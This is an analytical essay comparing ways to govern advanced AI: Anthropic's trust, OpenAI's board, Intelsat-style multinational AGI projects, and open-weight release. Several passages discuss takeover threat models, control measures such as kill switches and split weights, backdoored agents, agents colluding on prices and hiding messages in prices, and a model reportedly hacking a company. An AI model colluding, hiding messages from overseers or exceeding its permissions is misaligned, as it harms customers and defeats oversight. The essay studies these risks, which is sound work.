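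ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes experts who think those provisions give the company wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when public benefit starts to cost money.

### What happened at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board, which had full legal authority over the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with it. The staff revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recalls that Altman was back four days later and that most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. An independent review blamed a breakdown of trust and found that worries about AI safety had not prompted the decision, so the episode is weak evidence of what happens when a board intervenes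 for safety's sake. It is strong evidence, however, that formal control gives a board little power if everyone who would have to carry out its decision can refuse.

OpenAI has since strengthened its formal governance. Its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power over individual models.

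Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation in September 2026 and only observes the company's meetings. Christiano was one of Anthropic's first five trustees. Ordinarily, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee would have to intervene against him, and its members will remember that the board fired him in 2023 and that he was reinstated within days.

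### From a trustee to a model

If Anthropic's trustees became convinced that a new version of Claude was dangerous, they couldn't order anyone to withhold it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that under the IPO filing they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They could give advice and, if it was ignored, replace the directors they had chosen. The new directors could then instruct the chief executive or dismiss him.

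It is unclear whether such a decision would reach the board in time. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the company to defer to its directors over the release of a powerful model. The trust does get advance notice of certain major steps, which, on loops's reading of the charter, include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. In October, two of the trust's directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, made up the board's safety and risk committee. These arrangements could work quite well if the warning signs built up over months, but they would be far too slow for a model that became dangerous within a day of its release.

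A board that stopped a model would face pressures like those at OpenAI in 2023, and some new ones. Zinner reports that Anthropic has promised to pay about $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, nearly all of it for computing. The share sale brought in about $117 billion, so the company could afford to lose some income for a while. Shareholders would strongly object, but they couldn't vote out the trust's directors.

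Correcting a model would be harder than stopping it, because the company would have to train Claude to follow the directors' instructions with the same imprecise methods it used for the public's principles. The trust can only make the company more likely to spend money on that work and wait for the results.

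## An Intelsat for AGI: joint ownership by several governments

Anthropic's trust gives a few outsiders influence over one company. A more ambitious proposal is for several governments to own the most powerful AI together and stop anyone else from building a rival. The most detailed version is modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The plan would give more countries a say in advanced AI, but the AI itself would be more concentrated than it is today because a single project would have no serious competitors.

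### How Intelsat worked

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the country chose not to. The Soviet Union had just put the first man in space, and President Kennedy's government wanted a success that would impress developing countries, which a shared system would do better than an American one. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building its own network, which would probably have served only rich countries.

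Congress authorised a private company, COMSAT, in 1962. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat to own the satellites, with COMSAT as manager. Members put up the capital and paid for what they used. In return they received satellite service, a share of the profits and free access to the technical information.

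Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system. Americans made the most international phone calls, and the formula also counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii. The United States therefore started with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5% no matter how many countries joined.

That was enough to pass ordinary decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% on top of the American votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. But if the members hadn't agreed on budgets, contracts or launches after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which those three countries could supply without the Europeans. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

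The Americans got these favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later, when everyone expected their technological lead to be smaller. They kept the promise, and from 1973 the definitive agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. COMSAT lost management of the satellites after a transition that ended in 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up separate systems.

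Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and a Soviet rival founded in 1971 stayed small. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later weakened Intelsat's position, and its members privatised it in 2001.

This is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share a strategically important technology and give up its majority on schedule, but weaker evidence that a country would do the same with AGI. Satellites were valuable, but they didn't give their owners the means to refuse a renegotiation. Forethought also points out that America's lead in AI might grow with time, which would make the US less willing to trade later influence for a quick deal.

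### Members, access and locked weights

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the Intelsat model to AI and includes a draft treaty. The paper is unfinished, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but it is detailed enough for readers to check how the plan would work.

The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to later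 members, including companies.

The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would promise not to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ operations without permission. That is about twice the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

A country outside the project could remain "in good standing" by respecting the same limit and not attacking members. It could then use the project's models at a low price, without receiving their weights. It would also get a share of the profits and a commitment that nobody would use the AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all trade in AI and its products.

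Several measures would protect the other founders from the United States. Half of the computing would be outside American territory, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would take two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Any four could therefore keep the model locked. This resembles Pluralis's split models, except that governments would hold the pieces and could turn the model off.

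Forethought would do this only "if technically feasible", which is difficult because running a model normally means unlocking its weights on the machines that run it. Processors with sealed areas would help, but probably not if an American president sent soldiers into the American half of the data centres. The allies would then depend on noticing in time and on the kill switches still working.

### When the largest member can decide alone

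Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Major decisions would need two thirds. These include what the AI's constitution must contain, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. The ASI Alliance's compulsory votes covered none of these subjects.

Suppose one member has a share s of the votes and a decision needs a share q. The member can pass the decision alone if s is at least q. It can block the decision if s is greater than 1 − q, because the other members together then have less than q. Under a two-thirds rule, a member with more than a third of the votes can therefore block a decision. The table applies the treaty's two thresholds to different American shares.

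| American share of votes | Passes an ordinary decision alone | Passes a major decision alone | Blocks a major decision alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (for comparison) | No | No | No |
| 40% (Intelsat's cap from 1973) | No | No | Yes |
| 52% (the proposed share) | Yes | No | Yes |
| 67.5% (52 of 77 voting shares) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The situation in the last row could easily arise by accident. Companies can buy shares in the project but don't get votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, or if nobody had bought any of it yet, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry votes. The 52 American shares would then carry 67.5% of the votes, just over two thirds. If the 10% for countries in good standing carried no votes either, the United States would have 77.6% of the votes.

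In Forethought's summary of the plan, a second safeguard requires two thirds of the founders to also agree to a major decision. The United States would then need five allies, whatever its share of the votes. But the draft treaty's voting clause omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the vote. Negotiators could easily restore it, and the allies should insist on it, because without it they might have no formal say over a model's release.

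If other countries bought all 23%, the allies would be in a better position. The United States and the other eight founders would have 67% between them, so if one founder refused, the United States would need votes from outside the group. In each of these cases, the United States could block any major decision.

### A project that might end up governing the world

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first successful AGI project might become a world government without anybody planning it. The project's rules could therefore matter to everyone, whereas a satellite company's voting rules matter mostly to its customers.

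The argument assumes that alignment is achievable. Somebody must then decide whose instructions the AGI follows, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. A large enough intelligence explosion would soon give the project, and nobody else, superintelligence. The project could then quickly build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone from developing a competitor. It would be up to the board whether to hand power back.

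This depends on progress being very fast, lasting a long time and staying inside one project. Forethought says nobody knows whether that will happen, and treats its conclusions as tentative. If rivals catch up within a few months, or if AI takes decades to change the economy, the project would be more like a very profitable company.

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, since its government can watch it and take it over. A group of governments is harder to stop than one government, because it has larger armies, may control the whole chip supply chain and leaves fewer strong countries outside to object. Adding members therefore makes the project more powerful relative to everyone else, though it also makes a dictatorship inside the project less likely.

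For this reason, Forethought wants the members to be democracies that can restrain one another. It would give them fixed, weighted votes. If votes followed population, a country that could create millions of digital citizens might vote itself into power. If each country had one vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States.

The project would not include every country on equal terms, partly because the United States would probably refuse. Another reason is that many people support authoritarian government. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of rule by the military or by a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join.

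Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a much bigger gain than going from there to 8 billion. That is true if gains are measured in multiples of ten, but this measure gives too little weight to the people who have no vote. The argument also treats citizens as if they sat on the board themselves. Nine heads of government are fewer than the 25 people in nonplus's estimate of extreme concentration, though voters could replace most of the nine.

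The draft treaty would expire five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first, so that members could design something better with AI's help. Intelsat's members successfully renegotiated their own agreement, but the comparison is weaker if, as in the world government argument, the AGI project could dominate the world within months. Whoever controlled the project in practice would then also control the renegotiation. The kill switches and locked weights would have to keep working until members renegotiated the treaty.

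### MAGIC and a ban on everyone else

An earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), starts with a worldwide ban on developing advanced AI anywhere except in one highly secure laboratory. Governments would order cloud companies to refuse training runs above a set size, then track advanced chips and keep them from countries that didn't sign the agreement.

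Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a thousand times lower than in Forethought's treaty. Covenant-72B would have been legal, but the academic model Marin would have used more than double the limit. They would lower the limit over time, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing.

The two plans would also use a monopoly differently. Forethought's project would start with very large training runs to get well ahead, and its author would accept reaching AGI sooner in exchange for being able to slow down later. MAGIC would start by trying to build provably safe models that are no more capable than existing ones. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that also recommends MAGIC, argues that the laboratory could be this patient because the global limit would keep it out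 of a race.

MAGIC would offer membership to all countries, and its designers hope the United States and China might lead it. But they don't discuss whether governments would agree to the ban, and getting that agreement is the hardest part. Without a ban, a joint laboratory could be nearly useless. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that such a laboratory would become one more developer, two or three generations behind the leaders. It recommends an inspection agency instead, like the one for nuclear energy. Forethought's plan partly avoids this problem by hiring the leading companies, though they might not want the job if they could make more money outside the project.

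### Delay, rivals and theft

Intelsat took only two years to negotiate after Congress acted. An AI treaty might take longer, because America's allies have more to bargain with this time. Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories are currently irreplaceable in making the best chips, whereas the United States needed no allied technology for its satellites. Forethought expects a joint project to be more bureaucratic than an American one, and worries that this could lead to incompetent decisions or let a competitor overtake it. The 52% share partly addresses this by letting the United States settle everyday matters alone, which makes decisions faster but reduces shared control.

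China is a more serious problem. It would have to join a project with a permanent American majority, or accept a limit on its own AI in return for benefits that the members could withdraw. If it refused, the members might end up racing a rival bloc. The Soviet satellite system never threatened Intelsat, but the Soviet Union was well behind in the technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek, by contrast, has already trained a leading model.

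In late 2026 the US and Chinese governments were discussing AI, but not joint ownership of it. At a Washington summit in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, and CBS News reported no major breakthroughs. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where the US Treasury Secretary said they agreed to keep humans involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They still disagreed over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as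 trade, tech disputes linger*, which makes a shared laboratory unlikely soon.

Most other countries would also be left outside the founding group, which has less than a tenth of the world's people. Forethought concedes that this is unjust but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put any international limits on the United States. The compensation would be small, because the 10% for countries in good standing would be divided half equally and half by population, leaving even India with only about 1% of the project. That share could still be worth a great deal of money if AGI transformed the economy, but it would give India little influence.

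The project would also be a very attractive target for thieves. A monopoly could afford better security than competing companies, and Hausenloy and colleagues would cut MAGIC off from the internet and watch its scientists' private lives. They cite the Manhattan Project, which had about 130,000 workers at its peak and kept its purpose secret for years. But Soviet spies inside the project passed on the design of the bomb. Recruiting from many countries would make spies harder to keep out, so Hausenloy and colleagues would let every country join the ban but only a few take part in the most sensitive research.

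### What a monopoly could do for safety

The best argument for a joint project is that it could pause development to fix a dangerous flaw without losing its lead. Suppose a company finds a flaw that will take six months to repair, and its closest competitor is three months behind. If the company pauses to repair it, it ends up three months behind. A project with a year's lead could make the same repair and still be six months ahead. Forethought thinks that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion. Competing companies could agree to pause together, but each would have to trust the others, or a government would have to enforce the agreement.

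A joint project could also choose which kinds of AI to develop first. Intelsat is an encouraging example, though it supports government involvement more than shared ownership. AT&T preferred medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations. Intelsat used geostationary satellites, which stay above the same place on Earth and were better for poor countries. But the American government had its own reasons, including military ones, to want geostationary satellites, and COMSAT ordered the first satellite before the allies had any votes.

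The members would also have to use their lead for safety, but as shareholders they would lose money from a delay, and some might fear that a rival bloc was catching up. The two-thirds rule for deployment helps because a cautious minority could hold back a model that the United States wanted to release.

None of this would make an AGI do what the members voted for. They might agree unanimously that it must not be loyal to any one country, a condition Forethought suggests for its constitution. Engineers would then have to train that into the weights and check for hidden loyalties, using the same unreliable methods that companies have now. MAGIC relies on safer designs, but Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence for these so far. The world government argument assumes that alignment works. If it doesn't, the project would have built the world's most powerful AI with no rival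 system able to oppose it.

A monopoly might also slow alignment research. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that many independent groups would probably make faster progress, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. Outsiders also find mistakes. Amazon's researchers discovered the weakness in Fable's safeguards because they could use the model, which they couldn't have done if it had been kept in a sealed laboratory. The project could invite outside testers, but each would be another person who might steal the weights.

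## Open-weight models: whether advanced AI is safer in many hands or few

A joint government project would put the strongest AI under one organisation. Open-weight release instead lets anyone with enough hardware run the model without tokens, votes or permission. It is the widest form of decentralisation in use, and the models companies release this way are far more capable than any a blockchain network has trained. People who worry about concentrated power tend to welcome these releases, while those who worry about terrorists and hackers tend to fear them. Both sides have good arguments, but they are mostly concerned with different risks.

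### How far open models trail

The best open models are roughly four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Testers usually estimate this gap by finding the closed model that an open model matches and comparing their release dates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, does this for hacking. Its July 2026 results cover GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

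CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6. It rated the model's overall ability as comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more estimates, including one for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, for models released January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 |
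| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | about 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI, for GLM-5.2 | General | about 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The estimates come from different tests and show no clear trend. They compare only released models, so unreleased ones could be further ahead. AISI adds that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat them.

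Open models are cheaper too. AISI compared DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another open Chinese model, with Opus 4.5 on tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with frontier models within a year.

### The case for many holders

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction writer born in Egypt under a dictatorship, argues in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that concentrated power is the greatest risk from AI and that spreading AI widely reduces it. People who run websites need good AI to find security holes before attackers do. Customers can also switch between language models much more easily than between operating systems, so he sees no reason why one company has to end up with the whole market.

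Naam thinks several competing companies with closed models are already much safer than one company, and that open weights add further safety.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, makes a more political argument in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (July 2026). In the 1960s many people on the American left hated computers, which were huge and belonged to companies like IBM. Some Californian hobbyists thought small, cheap machines could free people, and their movement led to the personal computer. Barak would like AI to go the same way, but he admits that the technology is moving in the opposite direction, since more computing power makes AI more intelligent and data centres keep growing.

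Barak accepts that the dangers are real, but governments have often used real dangers to justify taking away freedoms, and he thinks people later regretted it. For example, there were many Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency faced real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. Barak also doubts that a temporary monopoly would give up its power, and compares it to violent revolutions, which often produce authoritarian governments. This directly challenges Forethought's plan, which relies on renegotiating the treaty later.

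The longest recent defence of putting advanced AI in many hands is Meta's manifesto *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026. In it, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argues that people want different things, so a single superintelligence could never be good to everyone. He would rather give everyone their own and let them keep one another in check. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity.

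The example works well because a trial has two sides and a judge who hears both, but it fits engineered diseases less well. If one person can design a dangerous virus, giving a million others the same ability doesn't cancel it out, and people would still need protection such as vaccines or air filters. Zuckerberg suggests faster approval of treatments and tighter control of dangerous materials. He also points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have. He says he would change strategy if harmful cases did appear. Meta could apply that change to a model on its own servers, but not to one it had already published.

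### Meta's interest in the argument

Zuckerberg sounded less keen on openness in 2025, when he cited the risks of superintelligence as a reason for caution, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*. A year later he promised to resume releasing "some" open models, and Meta announced one, Muse Glimmer, on the day of his manifesto, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026). Days earlier, a Meta model had hacked into another company, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026) in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

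PPC Land, an advertising news site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the manifesto and none of "advertising". Because Meta earns its money from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in one quarter, it can afford to give models away, and this hurts competitors that sell access to theirs.

The argument could still be right. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has tried to destroy Meta's business model, called the manifesto self-serving and full of ridiculous claims, but agreed with its defence of open-source AI.

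A more serious problem is that much of what Zuckerberg proposes isn't decentralised. Billions of people would use personal agents that Meta provides. Even if Meta couldn't read their conversations, it could presumably change the agents or withdraw them, as Anthropic had to do with Fable in June. Zuckerberg says Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models and check each release against them, but he also describes Meta as a founder-controlled company. Of his proposals, only open-weight release would put a model outside Meta's control.

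### What a release gives up

AISI lists several benefits of open-weight models, which developers cannot control after release. Users can run a model privately, adapt it, and know that nobody will change or discontinue it. Researchers can study its weights, which AISI does in some of its own safety work.

The same independence makes most safeguards useless. A company that runs its own model can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and ban users. People running a published model can leave out a classifier like the one Anthropic trained for Fable. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. AISI didn't need to do so with V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when asked again a few times.

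CAISI found that GLM-5.2 helped testers develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models did, although it resisted jailbreaks better than some other Chinese open models. Z.ai can fix such weaknesses in its next model but can't recall GLM-5.2. The White House's voluntary framework doesn't cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

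### The most optimistic developer decides

Because a release is permanent, it matters a great deal who decides. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne version of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

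Nobody in this story means any harm. But because each scientist can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, and that person is quite likely to have underestimated the danger.

Suppose nine developers have similar models, and releasing one would do more harm than good. Each developer thinks carefully but has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that release is safe. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of them releases is

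1 − 0.9⁹ = 61%

If all nine agreed to follow a majority vote, at least five would have to be wrong at once for the group to make a mistake, and the chance of that would be below 0.1%. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a similar approach, the principle of conformity, under which a person who could act alone should give weight to what the rest of the group thinks and hold back if most of the others oppose acting.

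This is a good argument for shared decisions about release, distinct from the usual one about fairness. Such decisions are hard to put into practice, though, because the nine developers would be rivals in several countries and any of them could ignore the vote. The curse can also make people too cautious. Under Buterin's plan for a pause, any one of the three signatories could stop the world's AI computing, so the most pessimistic one would decide.

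Publishing the weights then creates a similar problem on a larger scale. Anyone who downloads the model can misuse it, not just the nine developers, and some of those people will be reckless or malicious.

### One holder, five or a hundred

A simple calculation shows why the two sides disagree. Suppose that each holder of a powerful model has a 1% chance every year of causing a disaster alone. With n holders, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

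1 − 0.99ⁿ

Now suppose that the danger is a takeover. Each holder has a 20% chance of being corrupt, and a single honest holder is enough to stop the rest. A takeover then succeeds only if all n holders are corrupt, and the chance of that is

0.2ⁿ

| Holders | Chance of a disaster in a year, if one holder is enough | Chance of a takeover, if every holder must be corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
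| 2 | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.03% |
| 20 | 18% | practically zero |
| 100 | 63% | practically zero |

Almost all the protection against a takeover comes from the first few holders. Going from one holder to five cuts that risk from 20% to 0.03%. Going from five to a hundred can cut it by at most another 0.03 percentage points, but raises the chance of a disaster from 4.9% to 63%. If the assumptions are right, several competing companies with closed models would be safer than either a monopoly or an open release.

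The disaster column applies to engineered diseases, attacks on power grids, and an AI that someone releases to copy itself. The takeover column applies to a company trying to dominate its market or an official trying to rig an election, because other people with similar AI could expose and resist them.

However, neither column is reliable if the holders aren't independent, and they probably aren't. Take the five holders, and suppose there is a 10% chance that one government takes control of all of them together. To keep each holder's total chance of being corrupt at 20%, each must have an 11% chance of going bad separately if the government doesn't act. The chance of a takeover is now

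0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11⁵ ≈ 10%

That is about 300 times higher than before, although no individual holder has become less trustworthy. The worry is realistic, since several of the leading companies are American and nonplus considers heads of government the largest source of risk. Adding holders in different countries would help more than adding holders in the same one.

A disaster can be less likely when all the attempts to cause one depend on the same thing. A hundred people who want to make a biological weapon, for example, might all need the same closely watched equipment. If each had a 1% chance of success, the chance of a disaster would be 63% if their attempts were independent, but 1% if they all succeeded or failed together.

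Another weakness of the takeover column is that an honest holder might not be able to stop the others. Open models trail closed ones by several months, and Cotra worries that a small lead could become decisive once AI speeds up its own development. Zuckerberg concedes in Meta's manifesto that a self-improving AI running on a fraction of the world's computing power could outmatch everyone else combined. He wants companies to build enough computing power to stay competitive in self-improvement while using most of it for people's own goals. If they don't, even a million copies of an older open model might not be able to stop a president who has the newest one.

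The disaster column leaves out defence, which is unfair to open models. If more people have good AI, more of them can repair their software, and each attacker's chance of success should fall. But for a hundred holders to be as safe as five, that chance would have to fall twentyfold, from 1% to 0.05%.

### Attackers and defenders in 2026

Most of the evidence on this question concerns hacking. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that the attackers are using software that professional testers developed to probe their clients' defences. The software directs AI agents to look for weaknesses and keep trying. Attackers combine it with "cheap, capable open models" or with access to closed models bought from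 illegal resellers. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October.

Only three weeks earlier, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) had reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the number of vulnerabilities AI was uncovering. Security companies have noticed the increase too, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

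The NCSC's account partly supports the critics of open models. The agency doesn't say how many of the attackers used open models and how many used resold access to closed ones, so we don't know what share of the attacks would have been prevented by keeping weights secret. It also found no new methods. Attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply, their tools were noisy enough to detect easily, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. These attacks do real damage, but far less than the disaster in the calculation would.

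Epoch AI's report of 29 October is more worrying, because it shows how an open model can use security fixes to build attacks. When programmers repair a security flaw in Firefox, the repaired code becomes public before the update reaches users, and anyone who compares it with the old code can work out what was wrong. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 these published repairs, and it produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox. The attacks cost about $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim. Browser makers could send out updates sooner, but many organisations take weeks to install them.

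Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because he thinks defenders can't yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake and crashes somebody's server, but a hospital would be much more reluctant to let an agent act freely on its own network.

Other examples are more encouraging. The Linux project repaired over a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, says AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in that The Next Web links to OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit,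 thinks this is overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week, but hospitals can't adapt that quickly.

Open models have helped both sides, and there is no sign that they have made defenders twenty times better. Timing may matter more than permanent secrecy. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to fix their systems with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. A developer that waited until the most important repairs were made would lose less by publishing than one that released its model immediately. The delay would only work if other developers waited too, which is the same problem the nine developers faced.

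### Training that may not carry over

Nobody can yet reliably train a model to pursue the intended aims, although the discussion so far has assumed that a model does whatever its holder wants. This problem, called alignment, applies to one careful company as much as to a million people who download a model.

Anthropic's own research indicates how unreliable the training is. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older Claude model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested its own behaviour in very different, fictional dilemmas. Its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

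When they instead trained a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved, but it did no better in separate audits because it had learned to behave well in only one sort of situation. It is encouraging that some kinds of training do carry over to new situations, but a developer who looked only at the test score couldn't have told the two models apart.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies what goes on inside models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This admission deserves some weight because Anthropic would benefit from saying that its training works well.

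The case for keeping advanced AI in few hands depends on the holders' caution making up for their power. Unreliable training weakens that case, because even a careful company could miss a flaw in a model and release it to hundreds of millions of people at once. The company could at least repair or withdraw the model once someone noticed the flaw.

Misalignment also weakens the case for many holders. An honest holder who relies on a misaligned model may not be able to stop anyone. Developers use similar training methods and often build on one another's models, so their models could share flaws. Five holders running versions of the same open model with the same hidden fault may provide little more protection than one.

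Zuckerberg reasons that if billions of people are using and examining personal agents, somebody must have solved alignment, because people won't trust an agent that acts against their interests. But people can only reject faults they notice. An agent could book flights and plan meals perfectly for years and still contain a backdoor, or behave badly in a rare situation that no user has met yet. People could also be happy with an agent that helps them at someone else's expense.

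### When each agent seems safe

Even if every model passed its tests, many of them together might not be safe. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out that most alignment methods deal with one AI at a time. They think general intelligence might first appear in a group of narrower agents that pass work to one another. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could search for company filings, a second extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth coordinate the work, though none could write the report alone. A large enough network might eventually do nearly anything a person can, and people might not notice because no single agent had changed much.

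Groups can also cause harm that can't be predicted from their members. Suppose Rosa and Sam run neighbouring shops that sell the same umbrella, which costs them $4. Each tells an AI agent to set the price that makes the most money over time. If both agents charge $5, the shops split 100 customers a day and earn $50 each. If both charge $8, they earn $200 each. Rosa's agent could cut its price to $7.90 for a day, take all the customers and earn $390. But if Sam's agent responded by bringing the price down to $5, Rosa would be worse off by the third day, so both agents learn to stay at $8.

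Neither agent has disobeyed its owner or been told to collude, but customers pay $3 more for an umbrella. An inspector who tested Rosa's agent alone would find that it follows instructions sensibly. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language models divided up markets in much this way without being told to. It also warns that agents could hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking prices or product descriptions.

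Zuckerberg's plan depends on billions of agents checking one another through competition. This is a serious weakness, because the agents might gain more by cooperating, especially if many are copies of the same model. But keeping AI in few hands doesn't avoid the problem, because one company can run millions of agents at once.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including tests of each agent, monitoring of the whole network and regulation. They would also keep markets for AI agents separate from the open internet and have people check what the agents do before it affects the outside world. They admit that central oversight of a very large network may be impossible. Open models would make oversight harder still, because anyone could run an agent outside these markets. Banks and large websites could refuse to deal with such agents, although criminals would presumably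 find other banks and websites that accept them.

### How the advocates reply

Supporters of open models can use much of this to argue their own case. If nobody can make an AI reliably good, it seems reckless to let one AI, or one company's AI, run everything. Barak writes on Windows on Theory that a model's personality, however good, is never a substitute for the democratic process. He thinks America has lasted 250 years because it relied on checks and balances rather than on its presidents being saints. He still supports safeguards, but wants people to judge them by evidence of how well they work.

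Naam would like the whole AI community to "use each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". A model from a different developer, with different training, is more likely to notice a fault in a model than a copy of that model is. Open weights also let more researchers work on the alignment problem.

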